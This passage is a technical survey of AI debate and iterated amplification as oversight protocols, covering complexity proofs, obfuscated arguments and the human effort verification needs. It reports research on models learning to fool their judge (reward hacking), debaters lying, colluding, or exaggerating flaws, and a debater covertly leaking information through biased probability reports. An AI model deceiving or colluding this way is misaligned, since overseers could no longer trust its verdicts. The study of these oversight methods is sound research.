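The theorem shows that the honest side has a winning strategy, but not that a model will learn it in training. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies debaters who don't know in advance how the judge decides and must learn this from the verdicts. It constructs cases in which debaters who try to beat each other can't learn to answer correctly, while debaters who cooperate learn after a fixed number of mistakes.

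An unreliable judge makes learning harder still. In ordinary online learning, where a learner sees examples one at a time, *k* wrong labels need not cause many more than *k* mistakes in the long run. For arbitrarily large *d*, Lechner and colleagues construct debates in which the best learner makes *d* mistakes with a perfect judge, but at least a constant times *dk* mistakes if the judge errs *k* times. These worst cases show that DEBATE = PSPACE alone doesn't guarantee successful training, though training may still succeed on typical questions.

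### Whether one debater would tell the truth

The most disputed assumption is that one debater argues honestly for the true side. In the example of the 900 answers, this assumption fails if Bob wants Alice's false claim to succeed. Each time she divides the range, exactly one of her two claims is false, and Bob can pick the true one. The person then confirms the last answer, and the verifier accepts a false result with nothing in the transcript that looks wrong.

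Chen and colleagues consider truthfulness the most worrying of debate's assumptions, and Guan and colleagues say that assuming it in effect gives the verifier a powerful ally.

Defenders of debate reply that competition should produce a truthful debater. In a yes-or-no debate with assigned sides, one side is always true, so the model defending it only has to try to win and be able to. If Bob lets false claims pass, he loses reward, so training should discourage him from doing so. As Brown-Cohen and colleagues put it in 2026, the verifier trusts neither prover and relies on their opposition.

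Barnes and colleagues make a similar argument about the judge. They tell the judge to assume that at least one debater is perfectly honest. The assumption may be false, but in theory it does no harm if honesty beats every dishonest strategy more than half the time, because the best strategy is then honest. They admit that training could still go wrong. If the judge reliably rewards only complete honesty, a model that lies a lot gains nothing by lying a little less, and may never learn the honest strategy.

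*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Brown-Cohen and Kenton, August 2026) provides some experimental evidence. The experiments, run at Google DeepMind, used reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). One language model, Alice, solved maths problems and another, Bob, criticised the solutions. A third model judged whether Alice was right, and its verdict determined the reward.

When Alice trained without Bob, the judge's scores kept rising while her accuracy peaked and then fell, because she was learning to fool the judge. With Bob, her accuracy levelled off above that peak. Debate closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's verdicts alone and training on the correct answers.

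The same experiments show that competition doesn't make both debaters honest. Bob wrote in bold and capitals and insisted that Alice's solutions had catastrophic, irrefutable flaws. In preliminary runs that didn't limit the length of his criticism, accuracy collapsed. Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept that Bob may lie, since they keep only Alice's first answer after training, but they worry that limiting his criticism could also hide real flaws.

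They also concede that debate gives accurate verdicts only if both models try as hard as they can to win, and that already misaligned models could easily collude. They plan to start with models that don't collude and to prevent training from making collusion attractive. This is reasonable for a developer who trains a model from an early stage, but it offers little to someone who must check a finished model that may already be untrustworthy.

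Even honest competition guarantees only the verdict. If a contract has three fatal clauses, Bob can win by naming any of them, so he could choose the one that embarrasses a particular colleague. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) analyses a protocol in which a debater reports probabilities and the verifier tolerates small errors. The debater can reveal information about an unrelated matter by shifting its reports slightly in one direction, and still win. The total revealed can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Holland and colleagues propose a check for persistent bias, which reduces the problem but gives the verifier more work.

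The two-model guarantee has a complete proof that holds for every oracle, so no proof barrier blocks it. Debate covers every task in PSPACE, but it depends on the two models continuing to compete, which no theorem about the protocol can ensure. Single-model proofs avoid this assumption because they hold against any cheating prover, but they work only for restricted tasks.

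## An honest debater that needs no extra computing power

The theorem DEBATE = PSPACE implies that the debater on the true side has a winning strategy, but carrying it out may take more computing power than any model will ever have. Researchers would like a stronger theorem showing that any model that can work out a right answer can also defend it with about the same computing power, even against a more powerful opponent. Without such a theorem, training might reward the model whose arguments are hardest to check instead of the one that is right.

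### Writing out every step

In 2023 Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved a theorem of this kind for tasks that a person could check one step at a time. They call their approach doubly-efficient debate, because it limits the honest debaters' work as well as the verifier's. Suppose a task is a program of *T* steps, some of which put a question to a person, and Alice claims that the result is yes:

1. Alice runs the program and writes down the result of every step. Where the program asks a person something, she predicts the answer.
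2. Bob runs the program too. He names one step that Alice got wrong and the earlier entries that this step uses.
3. The verifier reads only those entries and redoes the step. If the step is a question for a person, the verifier asks that person.
4. Alice wins if her entry was right, and Bob wins if it was wrong.

If Alice's result is false, at least one entry in her record doesn't follow from the entries it depends on, and Bob can find such an entry by running the program once. If her record is correct, any step Bob names will pass the check. Each honest debater does about *T* log *T* work, where the log *T* factor comes from keeping track of positions in the record. The person answers at most one question, however long the task is. Extra computing power doesn't help a dishonest debater, because it can't change the correct result of the disputed step.

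In the halving debate, the honest side needs just as little computation when the program runs in polynomial time. DEBATE = PSPACE requires so much computing power from the honest debater because it also covers programs that run for exponentially many steps, which no real debater could carry out.

The method also works when Alice has to find the solution herself. She might propose a research plan with a step-by-step justification, and the program would then check the justification and carry out the plan. People answer the verifier's questions during training. Once the model is in use, Brown-Cohen and colleagues would run the debates without people and trust Alice's output unless Bob reports a flaw.

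Another version allows for judges who don't always give the same answer. For each question, Alice states the probability that a person would say yes, and she and Bob jointly generate a random number that determines which answer goes into the record. If Bob disputes a probability, the verifier asks many people. In the caffeine meta-analysis, for example, Alice might say that three quarters of raters would find a clear flaw in one of the studies. If Bob objects, she wins if the share who find one is close enough to three quarters.

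Brown-Cohen and colleagues checked the proof of this version in Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, but the protocol can require a very large number of human answers. That number grows with *K*², where *K* measures how strongly the result reacts to small changes in the answers' probabilities. For the contract that needs a lawyer's approval of all 900 clauses, *K* is 900, because a tiny chance of rejection on each clause adds up to nearly 900 times that chance for the whole contract. *K*² is 810,000, so asking about every clause would take fewer answers. Even with a *K* of 1, the constants in the published protocol require about 20 million answers, though a more careful analysis would presumably reduce this.

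The more basic limitation is that Alice must write out every step in a form that a person could judge, which may take far longer than her own reasoning. If *n* steps of the model's own reasoning correspond to *n*³ steps that people can judge, a million steps become 10¹⁸. Doubly-efficient debate then doesn't help, even though the model can easily find the answer.

### Obfuscated arguments

Recursion seems to remove the need to write everything out. Alice could support her answer with a few large subclaims, Bob could challenge one, and Alice would then break only that one into smaller subclaims. The debate would follow a single path down to a claim that a person can judge.

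Barnes and Christiano reported a serious weakness in this plan in *Debate update* (2020). When they had people debate physics puzzles, dishonest debaters could often build a long argument that had to contain a mistake, but neither side could find it. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument.

For example, you can show that a number isn't prime without finding its factors. If 91 were prime, dividing 2⁹⁰ by 91 would leave a remainder of 1. The remainder is 64, so 91 isn't prime, but this calculation doesn't reveal that 91 is 7 × 13. Similar tests work quickly on numbers with hundreds of digits, while nobody has published a fast way to factor such numbers.

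Suppose that Alice falsely claims that a 617-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. She divides the possible factors, up to the number's square root, into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Bob has run the test, so he knows that one of the ten claims is false, but nobody knows how to compute which one. If he guesses, Alice divides the range he picks into ten again. Reaching a single number takes about 300 rounds, and his chance of guessing right every time is about one in 10³⁰⁰.

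Barnes and Christiano don't think that this particular trick would fool a judge for long, since a judge could learn to distrust arguments that list ranges of possible factors. They were more worried about a general recipe. To defend a false claim F, choose a statement A that is about as likely to be true as false. Then claim that A is true, and that if A is true, so is F. For instance, F might be "this drug is safe for children" and A might be "the liver breaks the drug down within a day". If A is false, the first claim is wrong. If A is true, the second is wrong. (In logic, an if-then claim counts as true when its first half is false.)

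Alice can defend each of the two claims in the same way, using a new uncertain statement each time. After ten rounds she has 1,024 claims. Exactly one of them is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one.

Bob's best honest reply is that each step has a small chance of being wrong and that one of them must be wrong. But a dishonest critic can say the same about a long argument that is correct. A judge who checks a few steps of the correct argument will find them all true, and the same will almost certainly happen with the obfuscated one. In the physics debates, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure about a single small claim for the honest side to win.

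An expert might recognise an obfuscated argument from experience, because they know that a certain approach to a physics problem tends to get messy. But a judge without that experience can't check this. Barnes and Christiano credit Irving and others with raising the general problem years earlier. They added the finding that people can construct such arguments in ordinary language, for every physics question they had been studying. They hadn't systematically tested whether other experts could spot the mistakes, so it isn't clear how common the problem is.

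They concluded that if the debaters run in polynomial time, debate can only establish claims in the class MA, which have short proofs that a randomised verifier can check. This class is far smaller than PSPACE. UK AISI wrote in 2025 that, on theoretical grounds, it did not expect debate training to converge to approximate honesty, because honesty can be "intractably harder than deception in some debate games".

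### A second oracle for machine intuition

The model with a second oracle, D, which represents the debaters' own intuition, describes the problem more exactly. Both D and the human oracle, H, may answer "I don't know", but D can answer every question H can and some that H can't. Each answer from D also has a longer justification made of steps H can judge.

Suppose a task uses 1,000 answers from D, and justifying each one takes 1,000 human-sized steps. The full record has a million steps. With recursion, Alice writes down the 1,000 answers, Bob disputes one, and she justifies only that one, so the debate needs 2,000 steps. The saving grows quickly if the justifications rely on further intuitions. With five levels in total, the debate has 5,000 steps instead of 10¹⁵.

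Alice can cheat by choosing questions to which D answers "I don't know" and writing down yes or no anyway. If only one of her 1,000 answers is false, Bob can't tell which, because he relies on the same intuition. He would have to check all 1,000 justifications, so recursion would save no work.

One early idea was to let Bob test Alice on a similar problem whose answer he knows. He could multiply two primes of his own and ask a copy of Alice that hasn't seen the debate which range contains a factor. If the copy claims that no range does, Bob can prove it wrong. But the copy may answer that it doesn't know, and nobody has found a good definition of when two problems are similar enough for this to count against Alice. For some problems, such as bitcoin mining puzzles, making up a question with a known answer is also as hard as solving one.

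### Estimating instead of finding the mistake

Code reviewers face a similar difficulty. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) describes a programmer who puts all the logic for a task into one giant function. The function is probably full of bugs, but both the reviewer and the programmer may be unable to point to one. The paper's solution is to have Bob estimate how likely each claim is to be true, instead of requiring him to say where the mistake is. Alice then has to show that his estimates are wrong.

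The current version of the protocol is in Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. Alice is the prover and Bob is the estimator:

1. Alice answers the main question, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether Bob's latest probability is too high, too low or about right. She then breaks the claim into subclaims.
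3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
4. A fixed rule calculates how likely the larger claim would be according to Bob's new numbers. If the result differs from his earlier probability in the direction Alice predicted, she gains the difference. If it differs in the other direction, she loses that amount. If she said "about right", she gains and loses nothing.
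5. Alice picks a subclaim to continue with, and the debate returns to step 2.
6. When a claim is small enough, a person judges it. Alice gains or loses according to how far this verdict is from Bob's probability.

Bob loses whatever Alice gains. The stakes rise from round to round, so an honest Alice can make up for earlier losses once Bob contradicts himself or the person contradicts him. Alice also receives a small opening reward, and its average size increases with how closely Bob's first estimate agrees with her answer.

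Suppose Alice submits a program with ten modules and says that it works. Both debaters can see that exactly one module is faulty, so the program doesn't work, but neither can tell which. If Bob had to pick the faulty module, he would be wrong nine times out of ten. Instead, he gives the program a 0% chance of working and each module a 90% chance of being sound, which is consistent because only one of the ten is faulty.

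Alice now chooses a module for a person to test. If she says that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so her average gain is zero. Her average gain is also zero if she says that 90% is too high. Bob's ignorance no longer hurts him, because Alice is equally ignorant.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any strategy Alice might use, some Bob keeps her average reward close to zero if she usually answers wrongly. He needs more computing power than she does, up to a known limit. This limit grows more than eightfold with each additional subclaim per round, and for ten subclaims it includes a factor of about a billion. So calling Bob's effort "comparable" to Alice's makes sense only if she splits each claim into very few parts.

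The proof also doesn't show how to find this Bob. It constructs him by adjusting his probabilities whenever Alice can tell them apart from the truth, which requires knowing the truth. A developer would have to hope that training produces him. Bob's strategy may also depend on Alice's. It only has to work on average over many questions, so Alice could still win with a false answer to a particular question.

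The guarantee is also weaker than the original goal when the dishonest side is more powerful. An honest Alice can beat any Bob if her argument meets the conditions, but the theorem covers an honest Bob only if he has access to the same abilities as Alice. In the discussion of the 2025 version, Irving accepts that a much stronger Alice could make arguments that Bob can't defend against.

### Arguments that one mistake can overturn

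Prover-estimator debate accepts a correct answer only if Alice can find a stable argument for it and answer every subclaim correctly. A step in an argument is ρ-stable if, for every ε, the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of being wrong whenever each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, no matter how the subclaims' errors are related.

For example, suppose that 66 of 99 studies find that a drug works, and the conclusion is that most studies find that it works. At least 17 of the 66 would have to be wrong to overturn that conclusion. If 17 of the 66, chosen at random, are wrong, each has a 17/66 chance (about 26%) of being wrong, and the conclusion is certainly wrong. So ρ is 66/17, or about 4. If only 50 studies had found that the drug works, a single error would be enough, and ρ would be 50.

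The contract with 900 clauses has a ρ of 900. Suppose the contract is sound and Alice says so, but Bob says it is certainly void. When Alice lists the clauses, Bob says that exactly one is bad and that each has an 899/900 chance of being sound. His numbers are consistent. Whichever clause Alice picks, the lawyer approves it, and she gains only 1/900 even though she is right about the contract.

An honest Bob would give the same numbers if the contract did contain one bad clause that neither debater could find. The protocol can't distinguish these cases, so for safety it gives Alice almost nothing in both. A lack of stability can therefore make the protocol useless for a correct argument, but it doesn't let a false one through.

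Beth Barnes, commenting on Brown-Cohen and Irving, was impressed by the mathematics but didn't think it should change many minds about obfuscated arguments. She pointed out that the stability requirement excludes any argument in which every step has to be right, such as a mathematical proof. She had originally wanted a way to tell correct long arguments from obfuscated ones, but this protocol rejects both.

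Barnes was discussing an earlier version with a mistake in its main theorem. That version defined stability using the probability of each subclaim given the earlier ones. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found the error, and the July 2026 revision uses each subclaim's overall probability instead. Barnes's objection still applies, because the new definition also gives a high ρ to any long list of claims that must all be true.

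Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters prove mathematical subclaims in Lean and use prover-estimator debate for claims that rest on a lot of imprecise evidence. This seems sensible for much of science, but it doesn't help with the contract, where every clause requires human judgement and a single bad one can still be fatal.

### The best protocol for a black-box judge

In 2026 Li and colleagues published a simpler protocol for the same stable arguments. Alice breaks her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob calculates how sensitive her conclusion is to errors, and she loses at once if the result is above an agreed limit ρ. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities from the same calculation, and the debate continues with that subclaim until a person can judge it.

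The measure is called fractional block sensitivity. Each subclaim gets a weight, chosen so that any set of errors that would overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The sensitivity is the smallest possible sum of all the weights. For the 99 studies, each of the 66 favourable ones gets a weight of 1/17, because overturning the majority takes at least 17 errors among them. The sum is 66/17, the same as ρ in the definition of stability.

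Stability measures how thinly errors can be spread while still overturning the conclusion. Sensitivity measures how many random checks it takes, on average, to find an error when the errors are in the worst possible places. The two are always equal because they are solutions to dual forms of the same optimisation problem. The robustness that Chen and colleagues require for single-model proofs is a special case. If a result still holds when any fraction ε of the answers is wrong, its sensitivity is at most about 1/ε.

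If Alice's conclusion is false, Bob picks a false subclaim with probability at least 1/ρ in each round, so he catches her with probability at least 1/ρ^*d* after *d* rounds. If ρ is 4 and there are five rounds, that probability is at least 1 in 1,024, and Bob would catch her at least 99% of the time if they repeated the debate about 4,700 times. If each claim has 99 subclaims, checking the whole argument instead would involve about 9.5 billion claims.

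This guarantee holds for each individual question, however much computing power Alice has. Each debater's honest strategy also works whatever the other does, which should make training more stable. Bob only has to understand the argument's structure, not which subclaims are false, so a trusted program could presumably do his job. The protocol therefore doesn't use a rival model's ability to recognise mistakes, although that ability was the original attraction of debate.

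Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better with a black-box judge. If every step of an argument has sensitivity at least ρ and its smallest claims are all different questions, a verifier helped by an honest Bob needs at least 0.98ρ^*d* queries to the judge to be right 99% of the time. This count includes Bob's predictions of the judge's answers, so the result limits Bob's computing power and doesn't contradict doubly-efficient debate, where the human answers only one question. When every subclaim has to be true, ρ equals the number of subclaims, and Bob must go through nearly the whole argument.

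### Which version a proof barrier blocks

A short argument with two oracles shows that the theorem researchers originally wanted is false for black-box judges under any set of debate rules. Suppose the question is whether a judge would reject any of a million documents. The debaters' intuition gives the right answer, but it doesn't tell them which document the judge would reject. Between them, the debaters and the verifier have time to learn the judge's opinion of only 3,000 documents.

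Suppose the judge either approves every document or rejects a single one, chosen at random. In each case, the dishonest debater can behave exactly as an honest debater on that side would if the other case were true. The two debates then look identical unless somebody checks the rejected document, which has at most a 0.3% chance of happening. The verifier's chance of reaching a given verdict is therefore nearly the same in both cases, so in one of them it will be wrong at least 49% of the time. The honest debater knows the right answer but can't reliably defend it, even though its opponent has no more computing power.

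An oracle construction can't refute the corresponding claim about ordinary computation, where the judge and the debaters' intuition are both programs that anyone can inspect. Refuting it any other way would also be very hard. If P = PSPACE, a debater could always find a winning move in polynomial time, even against an obfuscated argument, because working out who wins from a given point in a debate is a PSPACE problem. So an unconditional proof that some obfuscated arguments defeat every polynomial-time honest debater would also prove P ≠ PSPACE, and would have to get past the relativization and algebrization barriers.

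This last step is an inference from the definitions. Li and colleagues come close to it in remarking that finding flawed subclaims is not an issue if both debaters can solve every problem in PSPACE. The inference concerns only the difference between polynomial and faster growth, so someone might still prove that an honest debater needs, say, the square of its opponent's computing time, without separating P from PSPACE.

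Conditional results are easier to prove. If factoring is hard, Bob can't reliably win the debate about ranges of possible factors. But this result applies only to that debate's rules. In doubly-efficient debate, Bob could write out the calculation showing that the number isn't prime, and Alice would have to identify a false step in it.

Barnes still hopes for a protocol that can tell whether the debaters would be able to find a flaw if there were one. Mathematicians who understand each lemma in a proof can usually find such a flaw, but nobody can find one in the ranges of factors. The argument about the million documents doesn't rule out such a protocol, because neither debater there could have found the rejected document.

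## Amplification and the proof that a protocol beats direct judging

In amplification, a person judges with help from copies of the model being trained, and there is no opponent. Researchers would like to prove that this help lets the person judge more than they could alone.

### How iterated amplification works

Suppose someone wants to know the largest risks in a hundred-page design document. A person could give each chapter to an assistant, ask about the risks in it, and combine the replies. In iterated amplification, the assistants are copies of the model X that the developer is training. Christiano and colleagues call the person H, and they write Amplify^H(X) for the person and the copies working together. Training runs four processes at the same time:

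1. H answers sample questions with the help of X, and the developer records which subquestions H asks and how H combines the replies.
2. A second model, H′, learns from these records to imitate H's decisions.
3. H′ takes over H's role and answers many more questions with the help of X.
4. X learns to give the same answers directly, without splitting the questions.

At first X answers at random, so H can answer only questions that need no help. Once X has learned to answer those, H can rely on it for easy subquestions and answer slightly harder questions, which X learns next. If all goes well, X eventually approximates an "exponentially large team of copies of H". Splitting questions into subquestions only produces training data, and the finished model may reach its answers in a completely different way.

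Christiano and colleagues tested this on five small puzzles, such as finding the distance between two points in a network, with a hand-written program in place of H. Amplification needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split a question, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. X learned almost as quickly as it did with ordinary training but used about twice the computation per question. The experimenters already knew how to split these puzzles, so the results don't show whether people can split real tasks.

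### The tree of consultations

Theorists usually assume that training works perfectly, so that X gives exactly the answer that H would give with X's help. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) calls training towards this goal "imitative amplification". Under the assumption of perfect training, X's answer is the one a person would give after consulting copies of themselves, who consult further copies, and so on. Researchers call this HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH". The consultations form a tree, with the original question at the top and questions that need no further help at the bottom.

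Suppose each person in the tree is a polynomial-time program and every chain of consultations from top to bottom has polynomial length. The tree can then solve exactly the problems in PSPACE.

The tree can settle only questions that a program with polynomial memory can also settle, because such a program can work out the tree's answer one branch at a time, erasing each person's notes once that person has answered. For example, if each person asks ten subquestions and gets 1,000-bit replies, a tree with 20 levels of subquestions has 10²⁰ questions at the bottom, but the program has to store at most 200,000 bits of replies at a time, plus the notes of the people on the current branch.

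The tree can also solve every problem in PSPACE, by the same kind of halving as in debate. Suppose the question is what a program's memory will contain after 1,024 steps. The person at the top asks one copy what it will contain after 512 steps, then gives that answer to a second copy and asks what it will contain 512 steps later. Ten levels down, each question is about a single step. Each additional level doubles the number of steps, so a polynomial number of levels can cover an exponential number of steps.

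Both parts of this argument hold for every oracle because, as in debate, the people in the tree ask the lawyer only real questions, and a program that works through the tree can ask the same questions.

*Weak HCH accesses EXP* proves that if the chains may be exponentially long, the tree can solve every problem that a computer can solve in exponential time (the class EXP). "Weak" means that people exchange ordinary text of polynomial length. EXP contains PSPACE, but whether it is larger is an open problem. In the proof, each person is asked what memory cell *j* contains after step *i*. The answer depends on only a few facts about step *i* − 1, so the person asks copies for those, and the chain continues back to the start. The numbers *i* and *j* can be exponentially large, but they have only polynomially many digits, so people can write them down.

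The same result holds for recursive reward modelling, in which people use AI help to rate a model's work instead of giving it answers to imitate. Pointers further extend what amplification can do, as they do for debate.

All these results assume that the model has unlimited computing power and that training reaches the optimum exactly. Each round of training adds roughly one level to the tree, so building an exponentially long chain this way would take exponentially many rounds.

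### Strict advantage and P versus PSPACE

If a person working alone is a polynomial-time program, that person can settle the problems in P. Amplification with chains of polynomial length can settle the problems in PSPACE, and so can debate. So either protocol oversees strictly more than a person alone if and only if P ≠ PSPACE.

It would arguably be fairer to let the person read a short proof supplied by a model, which would extend the person's reach to NP. Showing that the protocol still beats the person would then mean proving NP ≠ PSPACE, which is no easier, because it would also prove P ≠ PSPACE.

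A relativizing proof can't show that a protocol beats direct judging, because it would also have to hold when the judge can query the PSPACE-complete oracle A that Baker, Gill and Solovay used in 1975. This oracle can determine who will win any board game with a limited number of turns. The judge can therefore solve any problem in PSPACE alone, by translating it into a game and querying the oracle.

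Consulting copies doesn't help this judge. A program with polynomial memory could work through the whole tree of consultations and compute the winner itself wherever the judge or a copy looks at a board. This requires boards of polynomial size, which they are if people have to draw them. The tree therefore still decides only problems in PSPACE, which the judge could already decide alone, so P^A = PSPACE^A.

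Amplification therefore does not give every possible judge a strict advantage. The claim that it helps when human judgement is an ordinary polynomial-time program is the claim that P ≠ PSPACE, which is still open. The board-game judge shows only that no relativizing proof can establish it.

An algebrizing proof can't establish it either. The tree would get Ã, a low-degree extension of A, but Aaronson and Wigderson choose an extension that a program can compute with polynomial memory, such as a weighted sum of A's answers added up one term at a time. The tree can therefore still decide only problems in PSPACE, all of which the judge can decide with A alone.

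Complexity theorists widely believe that P ≠ PSPACE but are a long way from proving it. *Simulating Time With Square-Root Space* (Williams, 2025) showed that any computation of *t* steps can be redone with memory of about √(*t* log *t*). The best general result for the previous 50 years was *t*/log *t*. It follows that some problems solvable with memory proportional to *n* take nearly *n*² steps, whereas earlier bounds had reached only about *n* log *n*. A proof of P ≠ PSPACE would need a problem that takes more than *n*^*k* steps for every *k*. Reducing the memory in Williams's theorem to *t*^ε for every ε above zero would be enough, but no relativizing proof can do that.

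Williams's theorem is about Turing machines with several tapes, a standard mathematical model of a computer. For simpler one-tape machines, the memory bound had been about √*t* since 1968. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists an AI-generated proof that lowers it to about *t*^(2/5). By Williams's reasoning, some problems solvable with memory proportional to *n* then take one-tape machines nearly *n*^2.5 steps, which is still only a fixed power of *n*.

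A proof of P ≠ PSPACE would have to rule out every efficient algorithm, including every neural network, whatever its weights. Fortnow makes this point about P versus NP on the blog Computational Complexity.

Chains of exponential length are already proven to be strictly more powerful than direct judging, because P ≠ EXP follows by diagonalization. The barriers therefore affect only shorter chains, which are the ones a developer might hope to approximate.

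### An advantage measured in questions

A strict advantage is much easier to prove by counting the questions people must answer than by counting the problems they can settle. Suppose a contract has *N* clauses and is sound only if a lawyer would approve every one.

A lawyer working alone has to read all *N* clauses. If the lawyer's strategy leaves any clause of a flawless contract unread, replacing that clause with a bad one doesn't change the verdict, so the verdict is wrong for one of the two contracts.

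Choosing clauses at random hardly helps. To be right 99% of the time on both sound and faulty contracts, the lawyer would still have to read at least 882 of the 900 clauses on average. This follows from the bound for a single untrusted model, which also applies when there is no model.

With a debate, the lawyer has to read only the clause that Bob names. If the contract is sound, the lawyer approves any clause Bob names. If it has a bad clause, an honest Bob names it and the lawyer rejects it. This works for any *N*, so the advantage grows with *N* without limit. The doubly-efficient debate of Brown-Cohen and colleagues gives a similar advantage on any task that people could check step by step.

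The proof depends on missing information, so the barriers don't block it. Someone who hasn't read a clause can't work out the lawyer's verdict on it, even with unlimited computing power. The proof would therefore still be correct if P = PSPACE, and it doesn't have to rule out every efficient algorithm.

The board-game judge is consistent with this theorem, which shows that every strategy that skips a clause fails for *some* set of verdicts. If the verdicts follow a known rule, a single question may settle them all. For example, if a clause were bad exactly when White loses a corresponding board game, one could ask the board-game judge about a single larger game that White wins only by winning all *N* games. Similarly, a lawyer may know from experience that some standard clauses are safe to skip, but skipping them relies on an assumption about the unread clauses.

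Amplification reduces the number of clauses each person has to read, but not the total. If everyone in the tree handles ten items, three levels cover 1,000 clauses, and somebody still reads each one. A person working alone could not check all 1,000 by reading only ten, so amplification has a strict advantage over direct judging when each person's work is limited. This advantage doesn't depend on any unproved assumption.

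The total falls only when trained models replace the copies of the person. The models' verdicts then need to be right, and a few spot checks can't guarantee that for a contract with a single bad clause.

### Whether training preserves the tree's answers

Training X to give the amplified answers directly is called *distillation*. The theorems about the tree assume perfect distillation, but in practice a trained model will sometimes be wrong.

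Small errors can add up quickly. A tree with three levels below the top question, in which each question above the bottom level leads to ten subquestions, contains 1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,111 questions. Suppose the model makes a mistake of its own on 0.1% of them, independently each time, and that one wrong reply is enough to spoil the final answer, as with the contract. The probability that every answer is right is 0.999^1,111, or about 33%. Raising that to 99% would require an error rate of about one in 110,000 questions.

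The calculation can be extended to repeated rounds of training. Let *e*ₜ be the probability that the model is wrong after *t* rounds, and suppose each new round adds a probability δ of imitating the amplified answer incorrectly. If a person asks *k* subquestions and needs every reply to be right, then

*e*ₜ₊₁ ≤ *k* *e*ₜ + δ.

If the initial error is δ, the error after *d* rounds is at most δ(1 + *k* + *k*² + … + *k*^*d*). This bound holds even if the mistakes are correlated, but it grows exponentially with *d*.

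Errors grow more slowly if the answer stays correct when some replies are wrong. For a step that is ρ-stable, in the sense used for prover-estimator debate, ρ replaces *k* in the formula. Suppose every question in the tree is a majority vote over 99 subquestions, split 66 to 33 like the drug studies. Then ρ is about 3.9. With three levels and a δ of 0.1%, the tree has nearly a million questions at the bottom, and the final error is at most about 8%.

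Another remedy is to ask three copies of the model each subquestion and take the majority answer. In the tree where each question has ten subquestions, this would keep the final error close to 0.1% if the copies made independent mistakes. But they are copies of one model and will often make the same mistake. If they always did, the final answer would still be wrong about two thirds of the time.

The error rate also depends on which questions one counts. Christiano and colleagues point out that the training questions have to cover all the subquestions people ask, as well as the questions the developer cares about. A model could be 99.9% accurate on the training questions and much worse on an unusual subquestion that decides the result. People also ask different questions as X's replies improve.

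*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* describes a version of amplification with an added safeguard. Whenever the training target changes, the person inspects the new model with that model's help. This could expose some problems that the answers alone don't show. But an error in the model could also spoil the inspection, because the person relies on the model to carry it out.

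The proof barriers have no bearing on how well a model learns, which depends on the data, the network and the training method. Resolving P versus PSPACE wouldn't settle how well it learns either. If P = PSPACE, some polynomial-time program matches the tree on every question, but training might not find it. If P ≠ PSPACE, the tree has the strict advantage that researchers want to prove, but no polynomial-time model can match it on every question.

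## The minimum human effort a debate requires

A developer who plans to use debate needs to know how much human reading it requires. Any protocol that works gives an upper bound. Researchers would also like a lower bound, which is a proof that a particular task needs at least a certain amount of reading under any debate rules. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen et al., February 2026) introduced a way to measure this and found that the known minimum is very low. Proving a higher minimum for an ordinary task is about as hard as solving some long-standing problems about circuits.

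### Counting the bits a verifier reads

The task is to compute a function *f* that takes *n* bits and outputs yes or no. In the contract example, the *n* bits are the lawyer's verdicts on the clauses, which both debaters can predict. The debaters take turns writing bits, one arguing for yes and the other for no. The verifier then reads bits one at a time, from the input or from the debate, and may use what it has read to choose the next bit. The *debate query complexity* of *f*, written DQC(*f*), is the fewest bits a verifier can read and still always reach the right answer when the debater arguing for that answer plays well. The debate may be as long as the rules allow, and the debaters have unlimited computing power.

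A verifier that reads ℓ bits has one place to look first, at most two to look second, at most four to look third, and so on. Over all possible debates, it can look in at most 2^ℓ − 1 places. If every input bit can affect the result, the verifier must be able to look at each of them, so 2^ℓ − 1 is at least *n*, and DQC(*f*) is greater than log₂ *n*. For a contract with 900 clauses, the verifier must read at least 10 bits, because nine bits allow at most 511 places.

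The verifier can decide whether the contract is sound by reading eleven bits. The debater who says it is unsound uses ten bits to name a clause, and the lawyer's verdict on that clause takes one more.

Letting the verifier toss coins hardly lowers the minimum. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that a verifier that may be wrong a third of the time still has to read at least log *n* − 3 bits, or seven for the contract. For each input bit, they take two inputs that differ only in that bit and have opposite answers. If each debater argues as it honestly would for the input that favours it, the same debate fits both inputs, and the verifier can distinguish them only by reading that bit. If it reads fewer than log *n* − 3 bits, there are fewer than *n*/8 places it could look. It therefore can't distinguish the two inputs in at least seven eighths of the pairs, so it is wrong at least 7/16 of the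 time.

### Twenty-three bits for a million gates

The main upper bound is log(size) + 3, where "size" is the number of gates in a circuit that computes *f*. Suppose the circuit has a million gates, each with two inputs:

1. Alice, who argues for no, writes down the output of every gate.
2. Bob names a gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. If Alice's own record ends in a yes, he names the last gate instead. A gate's number takes 20 bits, because 2²⁰ is just over a million.
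3. The verifier reads those 20 bits, then Alice's value for that gate and the values of its two inputs. That makes 23 bits.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this cross-examination, although nobody questions a copy of a debater. It works like the written record in doubly-efficient debate. Doubling the size of the circuit adds only one bit to what the judge has to read, so a circuit with a billion gates takes 33 bits. A circuit with 899 gates can determine whether the number of yeses among 900 answers is odd, and the minimum for that question is between 10 and 13 bits.

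Another method works better for circuits with few layers. The debaters trace a path back from the output. At an AND gate that supposedly outputs 0, the debater for no points to an input that is 0. At an OR gate that supposedly outputs 1, the debater for yes points to an input that is 1. The verifier reads one bit per layer for the direction, then the input bit at the end of the path. The contract needs ten layers of AND gates, so the verifier again reads 11 bits. But for a circuit with a million gates in 1,000 layers, the verifier reads 1,001 bits with this method and 23 with cross-examination.

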